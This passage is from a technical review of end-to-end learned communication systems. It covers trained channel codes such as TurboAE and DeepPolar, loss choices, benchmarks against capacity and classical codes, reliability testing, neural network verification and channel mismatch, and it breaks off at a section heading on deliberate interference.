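Training became harder when the network also had to learn the interleaver. *Turbo Autoencoder with a Trainable Interleaver* (Chahine, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 40-bit messages. When trained on an AWGN channel, the system performed worse than TurboAE with a fixed random interleaver, and its error rate stopped improving early. When trained on a mildly fading channel, it improved steadily, averaged over five runs, and then beat both TurboAE and the LTE turbo code on AWGN. Chahine and colleagues conjecture that the random channel gains help the encoder escape a poor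 optimum. But fading also changes the loss, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

TurboAE ends up with encoding functions close to parities. Devroye and colleagues examined the three functions in its binary version. One is exactly a parity of four neighbouring bits. Another matches the inverted parity of five bits on 29 of the 32 possible inputs. The third matches no parity on more than 75% of inputs. At the start of training the dominant components are almost always single bits, and parities of several bits become dominant later.

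An encoder whose three streams each copy a single bit is a repetition code. Devroye and colleagues suspect that every set of three different parities is a local minimum of the loss. They tested this by fixing a classical decoder and measuring the loss along straight lines between pairs of such sets. The end points were always minima along the line, but a minimum along one line can still be a saddle point in other directions. If they are right, repetition is one of these minima, and the encoder starts training near it. Getting stuck there could explain part of the trouble with joint training, though this is also an inference.

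A landscape without poor local optima does not guarantee easy training. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies the parity of $n$ bits in a network that combines the bits pairwise in a tree. The smallest-norm solutions include no poor local optima. But from a point where the network has half learned the parity, a small step of size $\varepsilon$ along any downhill path lowers the loss by only about $\varepsilon^{n/2}$. For 100 bits, a step of 0.1 would lower the loss by about $10^{-50}$. A long chain of gains has the same kind of plateau.

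### Learned codes since 2024

Polar codes are another source of structure. Their encoder turns two bits $(u,v)$ into $(u\oplus v,\,v)$, where $\oplus$ is the parity of two bits, and repeats this step over the whole block. Some input positions then become very reliable and others very noisy, and the code sends data only through the reliable ones.

*DeepPolar* (Hebbar, Ankireddy and colleagues, 2024) sends 37 bits in 256 symbols, replacing the parities with small neural networks that work on groups of 16 positions. Training covers well under 1% of the $2^{37}$ (about 137 billion) possible messages, so the researchers trained the groups first, starting with one message bit and adding one at a time. They then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training the full code. This curriculum resembles the easy-to-hard training that helps with composed functions, and it greatly improved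 reliability at high SNR.

DeepPolar had a lower BER than a polar code with successive cancellation but a higher BLER. When Hebbar and colleagues fixed the classical polar encoder and trained only the decoder, the decoder matched successive cancellation, so the gain in BER came from the learned encoder. *DeepPolar+* (2025) changed the decoder and the loss, and trained for 75% fewer epochs. At the same size, it needs 0.4 dB less SNR than successive cancellation to reach a BER of one in 10,000, and it matches successive cancellation's BLER. Neither comparison includes list decoding, which Hebbar and colleagues say performs markedly better.

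| Learned code | Message bits / symbols | Compared with classical codes |
|---|---|---|
| TurboAE | 100 / 300 | similar or better BER at low SNR, behind LDPC and polar above about 2 dB |
| ProductAE | 100 / 300 | 0.35 dB better than LDPC at a BER of $10^{-4}$ |
| ProductAE | 300 / 600 | about 1.5 dB better than polar with successive cancellation at a BER of $10^{-5}$ |
| Serial TurboAE, component training | 1,024 / 2,048 | about 0.1 dB behind the LTE turbo code, with an error floor |
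| DeepPolar+ | 37 / 256 | 0.4 dB better BER than polar with successive cancellation, same BLER |

Much of the newer work uses transformers, but most of it keeps a classical encoder and learns only the decoder. *FM-Receiver* (2026), for example, builds on a transformer decoder for a given binary linear code. A linear code avoids the problem of $2^k$ messages because the noise has the same effect whichever codeword the transmitter sends, so the decoder can learn to predict the noise instead of the message. Jamali and colleagues note that this is not possible for a general learned code, whose decoder must handle messages that were not in its training data.

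Papers differ on how well transformer decoders perform. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* (2026) describes them as comparable to or better than conventional decoders. *Latent-attention Based Transformer for Near ML Polar Decoding in Short-code Regime* (2025) says that earlier ones were inferior, especially on short codes, and presents one that comes close to maximum likelihood decoding for short polar codes. The assessments may differ because they are based on different codes and conventional decoders.

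According to *Lowering the Error Floor of Error Correction Code Transformer* (2025), Choukroun and Wolf optimised an encoder and a transformer decoder together. Joint training has gone further on channels with feedback, where the receiver sends back the signal it got so that the encoder can correct specific errors. On a channel with one transmitter and two receivers, *Deep Broadcast Feedback Codes* (2025) reports learned codes with a lower block error rate than analytical linear schemes of the same length. *MaskCode* (2026) combines a transformer with feedback and a classical outer code that turns 16 message bits into 31. Without feedback, about 1,000 bits still appears to be the longest message for which a learned encoder and decoder have come close to a classical code. They were trained at 64 bits.

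## How close do trained systems come to the best possible performance?

Training loss can level off whether a design is excellent or poor, so designers need a benchmark from outside the training run. Five are in common use: channel capacity, limits for finite block lengths, optimal decoding of the learned code, the best classical design, and the results of many restarts. These measure different things, and several reported gains have shrunk or disappeared when researchers switched to a better benchmark.

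### Limits from theory

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which any code can send information with an error rate as low as desired. For real numbers sent over an AWGN channel, it is $C=\tfrac12\log_2(1+S)$ bits per symbol, where $S$ is the SNR as a plain ratio. No trained system can beat it, and codes can approach it only with very long blocks.

For short blocks, capacity is too optimistic, because many symbols can be uninformative at once, which causes a block error. *Quantized Polar Code Decoders* (2019) therefore prefers the normal approximation as a guide for short and medium lengths. For a block of $n$ symbols and a BLER of $\varepsilon$, the best achievable rate is roughly

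$$R \approx C-\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\;Q^{-1}(\varepsilon)+\frac{\log_2 n}{2n},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the information per symbol and $Q^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Gaussian tail probability $Q$.

TurboAE sends 100 bits in 300 real symbols. For a code of this size and a target BLER of one in a thousand, capacity gives a minimum SNR of −2.3 dB, while the normal approximation gives −0.3 dB. A designer who compared a trained code with capacity would wrongly attribute to training a 2 dB loss that even the best code of this length must have.

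The normal approximation is unreliable for blocks of only a few symbols, and it assumes an optimal decoder, which may be too slow to use in practice. Comparing a trained system with it also gives only the total gap, without showing whether the transmitter or the receiver causes it.

### Is the code or the decoder at fault?

Decoding the learned code with a maximum likelihood decoder shows whether the receiver or the transmitter limits performance. If this decoder makes far fewer errors than the trained receiver, the receiver is decoding poorly. Any gap that remains between this decoder's error rate and that of the best known code is due to the transmitter.

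*Learning Robust Representations for Communications over Noisy Channels* (2024) applies this test to an earlier autoencoder design. The learned decoder did worse than maximum likelihood decoding of the same learned code, and even with maximum likelihood decoding, the learned code did worse than the (8,4) Hamming code. Ninkovic and Vukobratovic instead gave their trained decoder the codewords of the (7,4) Hamming code, and it made no more errors than the maximum likelihood decoder. Judging by the run they tested, the decoder was not what limited their weaker runs.

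A code can also be good for one decoder and mediocre for another. *GNN-based Auto-Encoder for Short Linear Block Codes* (2024) describes codes trained together with an iterative neural decoder. The learned code with 16 message bits and 32 symbols also did well under optimal decoding. The one with 45 message bits and 63 symbols did worse under optimal decoding than the classical BCH code of the same size, which reaches the normal approximation. Training minimised the iterative decoder's errors, so this result doesn't mean that training failed to do that.

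Brute-force optimal decoding is practical only up to about 16 message bits. Some longer linear codes have faster exact decoders, but nonlinear learned codes usually do not.

A learned system can be compared with a classical design at any length. The comparison shows whether the learned system is worth using, but the result depends on the classical design chosen, and both systems may be far from the optimum. Repeating the training from different starting weights shows how much the result depends on those weights. The best run proves that the architecture can do at least that well, but even if all runs agree, they may not have found the optimum. When Liu and colleagues trained eight signals at 0 dB, runs from different starting weights all merged the same two points.

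### A minimum SNR for one-bit receivers

Balevi and Andrews (2019), in *Autoencoder-Based Error Correction Coding for One-Bit Quantization*, tried to measure imperfect training against a theoretical limit. Receivers with many antennas need many analogue-to-digital converters, so using converters that record only the signal's sign saves power and hardware. Most classical codes were not designed for receivers with these one-bit converters, so a learned code might have an advantage.

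Their first theorem is about an autoencoder with a one-hot input, a softmax output and the cross-entropy loss. They claim that, at any block length, the encoder and decoder at the global minimum of the loss have the lowest possible error probability. They concede that training to the global minimum is "challenging or impossible", because gradient descent is likely to stop in a local minimum.

Since they could not produce a perfectly trained autoencoder, they calculated the SNR above which one should make almost no errors. Let $\gamma$ be the transmit SNR, $\theta$ a weight of the encoder, and $H_2(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $p$. They bound the information per received sign by

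$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\,1-H_2\big(Q(\theta\sqrt{\gamma})\big)\big].$$

Setting this equal to the code rate gives a minimum SNR of 1.051 dB for rate 1/3 and 4.983 dB for rate 1/2. If a trained system needs a higher SNR to bring its BER below about one in 100,000, they count the difference as training imperfection.

This limit is given to three decimals, but it is uncertain for two reasons. First, it is an average over encoder weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which describes an encoder before training. A trained encoder can give every symbol the same magnitude, which makes better use of the power. With $\theta=\pm1$, the same formula gives a minimum of −0.55 dB at rate 1/3. Second, the scale is unclear. The formula uses the SNR per transmitted number, but the published capacity curve is labelled $E_b/N_0$, and −0.55 dB on the first scale is 1.2 dB on the second. The true limit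 is therefore either about 1.6 dB below the published one or slightly above it, depending on the scale of the measured error rates. This uncertainty is too large to measure a loss from training of a few tenths of a decibel.

Unlike the system in the theorem, the one they built takes the bits directly, because a one-hot input would be too large, and uses the squared error as its loss. The sign operation blocks the gradient, so they first trained the decoder while the encoder kept its random weights. They then froze the decoder and trained the encoder to reproduce the intermediate signals that the decoder had learned to decode.

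Balevi and Andrews did not expect this network to be reliable on its own, so they added the rate-1/3 turbo code of the LTE standard around it. The turbo encoder protects the message, and the autoencoder transmits the coded bits in groups of 64. For QPSK and a pulse with twice the minimum bandwidth, the combination performed almost as well as the same turbo code with unquantised samples. With less bandwidth it performed somewhat worse, but still beat the turbo code alone on one-bit samples. For 16-QAM, the turbo code alone was not good enough with one-bit samples, while the combination stayed a nearly constant number of decibels behind the unquantised system.

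They conclude that their training method can approach a perfectly trained autoencoder. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the turbo code corrects many of the errors that the network leaves. The network also sends and samples faster than one symbol per pulse period, while the formula allows only one sign per transmitted number. The comparison with the turbo code on one-bit samples is more useful because it shows a practical gain from adding the network.

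They explain the gain by proving that the network's output is Gaussian, which is the kind of input a turbo decoder is designed for. In the proof, the randomness comes from the starting weights of an infinitely wide network. In a working receiver the weights are fixed and only the channel noise varies, so the theorem doesn't establish that the turbo decoder's input is Gaussian.

### Does the lowest loss give the fewest errors?

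The first theorem of Balevi and Andrews is false in general. In their proof, they note that the loss $-\log p$ for a single message is smallest when the probability $p$ of the correct message is largest, and infer that the design with the lowest average loss also makes the fewest errors. But one design can have a lower average loss than another and still make more errors.

Suppose a transmitter sends one bit using either of two pairs of signals. With the first pair, noise flips the bit 15% of the time, and the receiver can't detect when. With the second pair, the signal is lost 40% of the time and otherwise arrives without error. When the signal is lost, the receiver guesses the bit and is wrong half the time.

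| Pair of signals | Error rate | Cross-entropy with an ideal receiver | Information received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped 15% of the time | 15% | 0.61 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Lost 40% of the time | 20% | 0.40 bits | 0.60 bits |

Devroye and colleagues constructed a channel for which minimizing cross-entropy does not minimize the error rate. The channel has four possible inputs and four outputs, and the transmitter picks two inputs to represent its one bit. Two of the possible pairs have the lowest error rate, 0.4, and two other pairs have the lowest cross-entropy, 0.943 bits. Perfect training on cross-entropy would therefore choose a pair that makes more errors than necessary.

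The two measures cannot drift apart without limit. *Nonlinear Posterior-Mean Feedback Codes for AWGN Channels* (2026) gives bounds for messages of $K$ bits and an ideal receiver, with the loss $\mathcal L^*$ in bits:

$$2\,\mathrm{BLER}\;\le\;\mathcal L^*\;\le\;H_2(\mathrm{BLER})+\mathrm{BLER}\,\log_2(2^K-1).$$

The two pairs above lie exactly at the ends of this range. For 16 messages and a loss of 0.01 bits, the BLER can be anywhere from about 0.0006 to 0.005. A very small loss therefore guarantees a small error rate, but two trained systems with the same loss may differ eightfold in BLER.

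As with the training SNR, the right measure depends on what follows the receiver. A long error-correcting code could carry 0.60 message bits per transmitted bit with the second pair, because the receiver knows which bits are missing, but only 0.39 with the first. Without an outer code, the first pair is better. Cammerer and colleagues found a similar trade-off at low SNR. When they trained for bitwise decoding, the 16 constellation points gathered in groups whose labels differ in only one bit. The receiver can hardly read that bit, but it reads the others more reliably, and the total information goes up. This constellation does worse when judged by whole symbols.

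### Training for error rates directly

Researchers usually minimise the cross-entropy of individual bits and assume that an outer code will correct the remaining errors. *Bit Error and Block Error Rate Training for ML-Assisted Communication* (2022) observes that papers seldom justify this choice. Training directly on the block error rate (BLER) is difficult because, like any error count, it has no useful gradient. A substitute has to be smooth and still behave like a count of failed blocks.

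*DUIDD* (2022), which describes a trainable receiver for multi-antenna links, trains first on the usual bitwise loss and then refines the receiver with a loss for whole blocks. If $\ell_k$ is the cross-entropy of bit $k$ in a block of $D$ bits, the second loss is

$$\ell_{\text{block}}=\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{D}e^{\ell_k}-D+1\Big).$$

Suppose the receiver gives the correct value of one bit a probability of only 0.1 and gets all the other bits right with certainty. Both the block loss and the sum of the bit losses are then 2.3. With 40 such bits in one block, the sum rises to 92, but the block loss only to 5.9. The second block would therefore count 40 times as much as the first under the bitwise loss, although the receiver gets both blocks wrong. Under the block loss the ratio is 2.6, so training concentrates more on blocks that it can still correct.

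*DeepPolar+* adds a block term to the bitwise loss. This term is the negative logarithm of the sum of $10^{-10}$ and the product of all the bit probabilities. Without the constant, it would be the ordinary cross-entropy summed over the block. The constant makes a difference only when the product is around $10^{-10}$ or smaller, as it is when the receiver guesses all 37 bits, and such blocks then contribute little to the term's gradient. The lower block error rate of *DeepPolar+* therefore probably comes more from its new decoder than from the block term.

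*Lowering the Error Floor of Error Correction Code Transformer* trains a neural decoder that works with conventional decoders before and after it. The error rate of the whole chain is not differentiable, so the training minimises an upper bound on it, which is a form of cross-entropy. The loss is also set to zero for every block with few enough wrong bits for the last decoder to correct.

### Four cases with stronger baselines

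*Benchmarking and Interpreting End-to-end Learning of MIMO and Multi-User Communication* (Song, Häger and colleagues, 2022) re-examines four settings in which earlier papers had reported that autoencoders beat conventional systems. For each setting, Song and colleagues trained networks of several sizes and compared the best one with a simple classical baseline, then with a stronger one.

| Setting | Simple baseline | Autoencoder against it | Stronger baseline | Autoencoder against it |
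|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two transmit antennas, one receive antenna, channel known to the receiver | Alamouti code with 16-QAM | about 0.6 dB better | Alamouti code with a 256-point constellation | equal |
| Two antennas at each end, channel known to both | QPSK with equal power on two subchannels | much better | bits and power adapted to each subchannel | slightly worse at low SNR, much worse at high SNR |
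| One transmitter with two antennas, two users | zero-forcing | about 6 dB better at a BLER of 0.001 | vector perturbation | worse at every SNR |
| Two pairs that interfere with each other | taking turns with 16-QAM | about 1 dB better at a BLER of 0.001 | taking turns with a 256-point constellation | equal to a learned one, worse than a lattice |

In the first setting, the Alamouti code sends two symbols from two antennas, then sends them again with the antennas swapped and some signs changed, so that the receiver can separate them easily. With four possible symbols, the autoencoder performed almost the same as the Alamouti code with QPSK, and its signals followed a very similar pattern after a rotation. The 0.6 dB gain with 16 symbols came from the positions of the constellation points. Replacing 16-QAM with a better arrangement of 16 points recovered about half of the gain, and choosing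 the two symbols together, as one of 256 points in four dimensions, recovered the rest.

Song and colleagues obtained both constellations by training an ordinary autoencoder on an AWGN channel. Learning the constellation improved on 16-QAM, but also learning the space-time code gave no further gain. A designer could have done as well by training only the constellation, on the much simpler AWGN channel, and combining it with a space-time code from 1998.

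In the second setting, the transmitter and receiver can turn the two-antenna channel into two independent subchannels, usually one strong and one weak. The simple baseline ignores this difference. The stronger baseline searches through combinations of BPSK, QPSK and optimised constellations of 8 and 16 points, and divides the power between the subchannels accordingly. The autoencoder learned to do something similar, but its BLER stopped falling somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Its transmitter network computes a new constellation for each state of the channel, and for a few states the result is very poor. When the noise is weak, these rare failures account for most of the average BLER. Training at a higher SNR lowers this error floor but may cause more errors at low SNR.

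The clearest gain from learning also came in this setting. Song and colleagues fixed the strength of the weaker subchannel at 0.5 and varied the other. When the other was between 0.7 and 1.2, the autoencoder beat the stronger baseline at an SNR of 12 dB, because it used the subchannels together while the baseline treated them separately. An autoencoder trained for one fixed pair of strengths did better still, but each pair needs its own training run. Training the general network took two million gradient steps with 10,240 samples each.

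In the third setting, the transmitter has to keep the signals of two users apart. Zero-forcing inverts the channel, which wastes power when the channel is close to singular. Vector perturbation adds offsets to the symbols to reduce the required power, and each receiver removes them with a modulo operation. Searching for the best offsets takes considerable computation for every transmission. The autoencoder might therefore still be useful as an alternative that needs less computation, although Song and colleagues did not measure the reduction.

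The fourth setting is the interference problem that Song and colleagues took from O'Shea and Hoydis, with 8 bits per message and four complex channel uses. They reproduced the jointly trained system's 1 dB gain over taking turns with 16-QAM. When the pairs instead took turns with a 256-point constellation that an autoencoder had learned for a channel without interference, the BLER was the same as the jointly trained system's.

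To find out what the joint system had learned, the researchers searched for a rotation that would separate the two users' signals. The rotation was eight-dimensional, with 28 angles, because four complex channel uses give eight real dimensions. After the rotation, nearly all of each user's energy was in its own time slots, so the system had learned a rotated version of time sharing, in which the users take turns transmitting.

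There is a theoretical reason why they found nothing better. In this test, each receiver picks up both transmitters at equal strength, so the two receivers get statistically identical signals. If one can decode its own message, it could decode the other one as well, so the total rate cannot exceed the capacity of a single link that uses the power of both transmitters. Taking turns, with each transmitter doubling its power in its own slots, reaches that rate for long blocks. This symmetric case is not a hard test of whether learning can solve the general interference problem.

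A constellation based on a four-dimensional lattice had a lower BLER than every learned system in the fourth setting, especially at high SNR. But on an AWGN channel at high SNR, the learned constellation conveyed more information than the lattice, and the autoencoder did well on its own training loss. The learned constellation might therefore be the better choice if an outer code followed.

### Gains from the receiver and gains from joint training

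A learned system often replaces both a standard transmitter and a standard receiver, so the total gain doesn't show how much joint training contributed. A fair comparison includes an intermediate system that pairs a learned receiver with the standard transmitter. Two recent studies report enough intermediate systems to split up the gain, at least partly.

Cheng, Chen and Ai (2025), in *Adaptive End-to-End Transceiver Design...*, simulated a mobile phone sending to a base station with 32 antennas. Conventional systems of this type send pilot symbols and begin each symbol with a cyclic prefix, a copy of the symbol's end that absorbs echoes. Cheng and colleagues left out both and trained a constellation together with a neural receiver. Potì, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Optimization of Short Reach Optical Interconnects based on Direct Detection*, studied a 10 km fibre link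 that carries 40 Gbit/s and uses a detector that measures only the power of the light. Their standard transmitter uses BPAM-4, a modulation whose four levels differ in size and sign.

| System | Change | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile link | learned constellation | QAM | about 1.16 dB at a BER of 0.001 |
| Mobile link | adapter modules in the receiver | the same system without them | about 2 dB at a BER of 0.001 |
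| Mobile link | no pilots and no cyclic prefix | the same system with both | 26.39% more throughput |
| Optical link | lookup table or decision tree as receiver | linear equaliser | up to 1 dB at a BER of 0.01 |
| Optical link | neural receiver | lookup table or decision tree | about 1 dB more |
| Optical link | small transmitter network trained with the receiver | neural receiver with BPAM-4 | about 0.8 dB |
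| Optical link | transformers at both ends | the small jointly trained networks | about 3 dB more |

In the mobile link, the receiver's adapter modules improved performance more than the learned constellation did. These modules adjust the network's internal signals, using the noise power as an extra input, and add about 5% to the receiver's computation. With them, the system needed at least 2.5 dB less $E_b/N_0$ to reach a BER of 0.001 than an earlier pilot-free design by Ait Aoudia and Hoydis. Both designs learn the constellation and the receiver together, so most of this gain appears to come from a better receiver.

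The conventional system uses two of every 14 symbols for pilots, and the prefix adds 6 samples to every 72. Data therefore take up $\tfrac{12}{14}\times\tfrac{72}{78}=\tfrac{72}{91}$ of the transmission, and removing the pilots and the prefix raises the throughput by a factor of $91/72=1.2639$, or 26.39%, if this causes no additional block errors. Removing them does cause slightly more bit errors at a given $E_b/N_0$, so the system achieves the full gain only when the channel is good enough for the outer code to correct them.

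Joint training makes this saving possible. In the learned constellation, one or a few points lie far from the others, and Cheng and colleagues interpret them as anchors that help the receiver estimate the channel. A conventional receiver can decode the same constellation if pilots are present, but without them the link depends on a neural receiver. This dependence becomes a problem if different vendors build the transmitter and receiver.

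In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a receiver with perfect knowledge of the channel had the lowest BER at every noise level, so better channel estimation could still lower the BER. *DeepRx*, a neural receiver that works with ordinary QAM, pilots and a prefix, had a slightly lower BER than the pilot-free system at low $E_b/N_0$ and a higher one at high $E_b/N_0$. The conventional receiver had the highest BER throughout, and a comparison with that receiver alone would have made gains that a learned receiver achieves by itself look like gains from joint training.

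On the optical link, Potì and colleagues report a gap of almost 6 dB between the linear equaliser and the transformers. About 2 dB of that comes from better receivers for an unchanged transmitter, and jointly training small networks adds 0.8 dB. The transmitter network has only 210 parameters, and a lookup table with 1,024 entries can replace it, so it adds almost no complexity once the neural receiver is in place. However, that receiver is currently too complex for practical hardware.

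The source of the last 3 dB is less clear. The transformers, which process 64 symbols at a time, replaced the networks at both ends. Potì and colleagues did not test a transformer receiver with the BPAM-4 transmitter, so part of the gain could come from the more powerful receiver. They also left the transformers out of their comparison of hardware costs because they were too complex.

All the jointly trained optical results come from simulations. In the laboratory, Potì and colleagues tested only the receivers, with BPAM-4 signals. The receivers needed about 0.8 to 1 dB more than in simulation, except the linear equaliser with a coarse converter, which lost more. This difference is as large as the gain from the small jointly trained networks, and nobody has yet tested whether that gain holds on a real link.

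## When can a learned communication system be trusted in service?

An operator has reason to distrust a trained transmitter and receiver if training may have stopped at a poor design, or if the system may have a defect that tests do not trigger. A poor design makes more errors than a good one, so the operator can detect it by comparing the system with a benchmark, and can still decide that the error rate is acceptable. The operator cannot make that decision about a defect that tests miss, such as a rare channel state in which every block fails, because the defect stays unknown until customers run into it.

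### What unreliable training adds

Both problems get worse when results differ between training runs, because testing one trained system reveals little about the next. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs produce a bad system, a designer needs 59 good runs in a row, since $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$. Published results rarely support such a claim, because papers often report only the best of several systems, as with TurboAE.

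The risk of a bad training run matters most if the system keeps retraining in service. A Hamming code is the same in every device and never changes, so evidence about it accumulates. If an operator instead retrains a learned system for each of 1,000 sites and 1% of the runs go wrong, about ten sites get a bad system, and the operator can find them only by testing every site.

Some training failures also do not show up at the SNRs a designer is likely to test. A (7,4) code with minimum distance 2 performs almost as well as the Hamming code at the training noise level but much worse on a cleaner channel. A test that stopped at a BLER of one in 1,000 would have missed the error floor that Song and colleagues found with two antennas.

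An error floor can also mean that training stopped too early. Sagduyu and Erpek (2026), in *Spectrum Adaptation of AI-Native Autoencoder Communications with Transfer Learning*, trained an autoencoder for a fading link with four antennas at each end. After a few passes through the data, the bit error rate still levelled off at high SNR, and the curves became steeper as training continued. The last part of such a floor is hard to remove by training, because few batches contain an error at high SNR.

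### How many error-free blocks are enough?

Suppose a system's true BLER is $p$ and its errors are independent. It then delivers $n$ blocks without an error with probability

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np},$$

which falls to 5% at about $n=3/p$. A designer who sees that many error-free blocks can claim with 95% confidence that the BLER is below $p$. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 blocks, and 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. If one block fails during the test, the requirement rises to about $4.7/p$, or 470,000 blocks for the limit of 1 in 100,000.

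At one block every half millisecond, a common setting in 5G, testing 300,000 blocks takes two and a half minutes and testing 3 billion takes 17 days. The designer has to repeat the test for every SNR and every type of channel, though a simulator can run many links in parallel. To pass the test reliably, the system also needs a true BLER well below the limit. If its BLER is half the limit of 1 in 100,000, it gets through 300,000 blocks without an error only 22% of the time, and even at a tenth of the limit, only 74% of the time.

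On a fading channel, errors are not independent. Suppose a learned system fails on every block in one channel state out of 10,000 and works perfectly in all others. Its BLER is 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. A test that sends 300 blocks in each of 1,000 channel states uses 300,000 blocks but has only a 10% chance of including the bad state. To find it with 95% probability, the designer needs to test about 30,000 different channel states, however many blocks are sent in each.

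Sagduyu and Erpek simulated about 100 million bits at each SNR. With 8 bits per message, that is 12.5 million blocks, enough to show a BLER below about 1 in 4 million if none of them failed. Simulations can measure lower error rates by generating noise that causes errors more often, then weighting each error by how likely that noise is in practice. This works if the designer knows which noise patterns are dangerous. For a classical code, they are the ones that push the signal towards the nearest wrong codewords. A neural receiver might also fail on patterns that nobody thought to simulate.

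### What can be proved without testing?

Classical codes face the same arithmetic, but a designer can often calculate their error rate as well. In the (7,4) Hamming code, seven other codewords differ from the one sent in three positions, seven differ in four positions and one differs in all seven. With symbols of $\pm1$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a wrong codeword that differs in $w$ positions looks likelier than the right one with probability $Q(\sqrt w/\sigma)$. Adding these probabilities gives an upper limit for the maximum likelihood decoder:

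$$\text{BLER}\le 7\,Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt3}{\sigma}\right)+7\,Q\!\left(\frac{2}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt7}{\sigma}\right).$$

At $\sigma^2=0.075$ the sum is about $9\times10^{-10}$. Calculating it therefore replaces testing the 3 billion blocks if the noise is Gaussian and the decoder has no bugs.

The same calculation works for learned codes of up to about 16 message bits; a 16-bit code has about 2 billion pairs of signals. But it assumes a maximum likelihood decoder, so it gives no guarantee for a neural receiver. For very short codes, the designer can avoid this problem by keeping the learned signals and replacing the neural receiver with a maximum likelihood decoder.

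A code with 100 message bits has too many codewords for anyone to list the distances between them. In a linear code, the set of distances is the same from every codeword, and the smallest ones can often be found from the code's algebraic structure. Learned codes are usually nonlinear and lack this shortcut. Devroye and colleagues found formulas that closely match TurboAE's binary encoder, so a long learned code can be partly understood. But TurboAE's decoder is a chain of twelve networks, and no formula describes when it fails.

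Neural network verification offers another kind of proof by sending a whole range of inputs through the network at once. If a layer computes $2x_1-x_2$ and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between $-1$ and 2. Repeating this for every layer gives a range that is certain to contain the output for every input in the original range. This output range is often far too wide, because the calculation ignores that a layer's inputs may change together.

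*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) certified the decoder of a learned system that sends images without a separate compression step. The certificates cover noise and errors in the receiver's estimate of the signal's phase. Simple interval arithmetic ignores the fact that a phase error rotates all symbols by the same angle. Suppose a layer subtracts the imaginary parts of two symbols that both equal 1. With a phase error of up to 10 degrees, each imaginary part varies by $\pm0.17$, so interval arithmetic allows a difference of $\pm0.35$, although the true difference is always zero.

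Le and colleagues instead placed the rotation in front of the decoder as an extra linear layer with only two uncertain inputs, the real and imaginary parts of the channel gain. For the largest decoder, this reduced the median certified error from 0.46 to 0.27. At a phase error of 10 degrees, their approach certified 192 cases as safe, while the same training method with ordinary intervals certified 19.

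They also had to change the training by adding a penalty on an upper estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant $K$, because a change of size $\varepsilon$ in the received signal changes the output by at most $K\varepsilon$. For the largest decoder, the penalty lowered the estimate from 215.6 to 25.5. The certified limit on the average pixel error then fell to 0.08 from above 1, which was uninformative because the error is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test between two software-defined radios, the worst error they observed was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128 for that test.

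These certificates cover less than an operator would want. They assume that the receiver corrects the signal's amplitude perfectly, and they hold only for noise within a chosen region, though Gaussian noise occasionally falls outside it. They also limit the error in an image, not the rate of lost messages. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) reports that Shen and Li used interval analysis to verify neural decoders for short BCH codes. These codes are classical and only the decoder is learned, so the method has yet to cover a jointly trained code of useful length.

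### A channel unlike the one in training

Every test and proof above applies to a particular kind of channel. Sagduyu and Erpek measured how an autoencoder performs when the channel in service is different. Their autoencoder sends 8 bits in 16 channel uses and has about 2.1 million parameters. They trained it on Gaussian noise alone, then tested it on Rayleigh fading with hardware imperfections, including a small frequency offset, phase noise, unequal amplifier gains and 10-bit converters.

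The BER stayed high at every SNR, and adding antennas hardly helped. This is unsurprising because fading rotates the signal by a random angle and mixes the antennas' signals, and the receiver had never had to undo either effect. The frequency offset alone rotates the signal by 3.6 degrees per symbol, or 54 degrees between the first and last symbols of a block. The experiment introduced fading and hardware faults together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

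The reverse case was much less harmful. A system that Sagduyu and Erpek trained on fading with the same faults also worked on plain Gaussian noise, and its BER fell steadily as the SNR rose. A system trained on a mixture of both channels performed well on each. Part of the mismatch problem is therefore a lack of variety in the training channels, which a designer can fix by including every effect they anticipate.

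For the others, the system has to adapt. Sagduyu and Erpek started from the system trained on Gaussian noise and retrained only the first block or blocks of each network on the fading channel, keeping the other layers frozen. This updated between 13% and 40% of the parameters. Retraining more blocks lowered the error floor, and retraining a moderate number nearly matched a full update.

They then chose which layers to retrain by adding up the squared size of the gradient for each group of parameters over a few batches from the new channel. They retrained the groups with the largest totals until they had used up a fixed budget.

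| Share of parameters, first blocks only | Share of parameters, chosen by gradient | Lower BER |
|---|---|---|
| 13.41% | 13.58% | chosen by gradient |
| 26.82% | 24.38% | chosen by gradient |
| 40.22% | 40.59% | chosen by gradient |

The groups selected using the gradient included later ones as well as early ones, so adapting only the layers nearest the input was not the best rule. Retraining only the selected groups also takes less time and energy, but it still changes both ends of the link, so someone has to test the new system. Ye and colleagues add that adaptation uses radio resources for measurements and feedback, which may not be worthwhile if the channel changes only briefly.

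An alternative is to update only the receiver. Cheng and colleagues freeze their trained network except for its small adapter modules, which they retrain for each new environment, partly because retraining the whole network on a few measurements risks overfitting. This is easier to deploy than a method that changes both the transmitter and the receiver.

*Rethinking the Foundations of Two-Sided AI Models for 6G* (Oh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that avoids retraining in service. The method trains a small table of systems in advance, each together with an artificial channel whose noise level is also trainable. In service, the transmitter adjusts its power so that the real channel resembles the artificial one, and the link selects the best system it has the power for. In an image test at SNRs from 0 to 30 dB, this gave better images than systems trained separately for each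 SNR, which deteriorated badly outside their training SNRs. A fixed table is also easier to trust because the maker can test each entry thoroughly once.

### Deliberate interference

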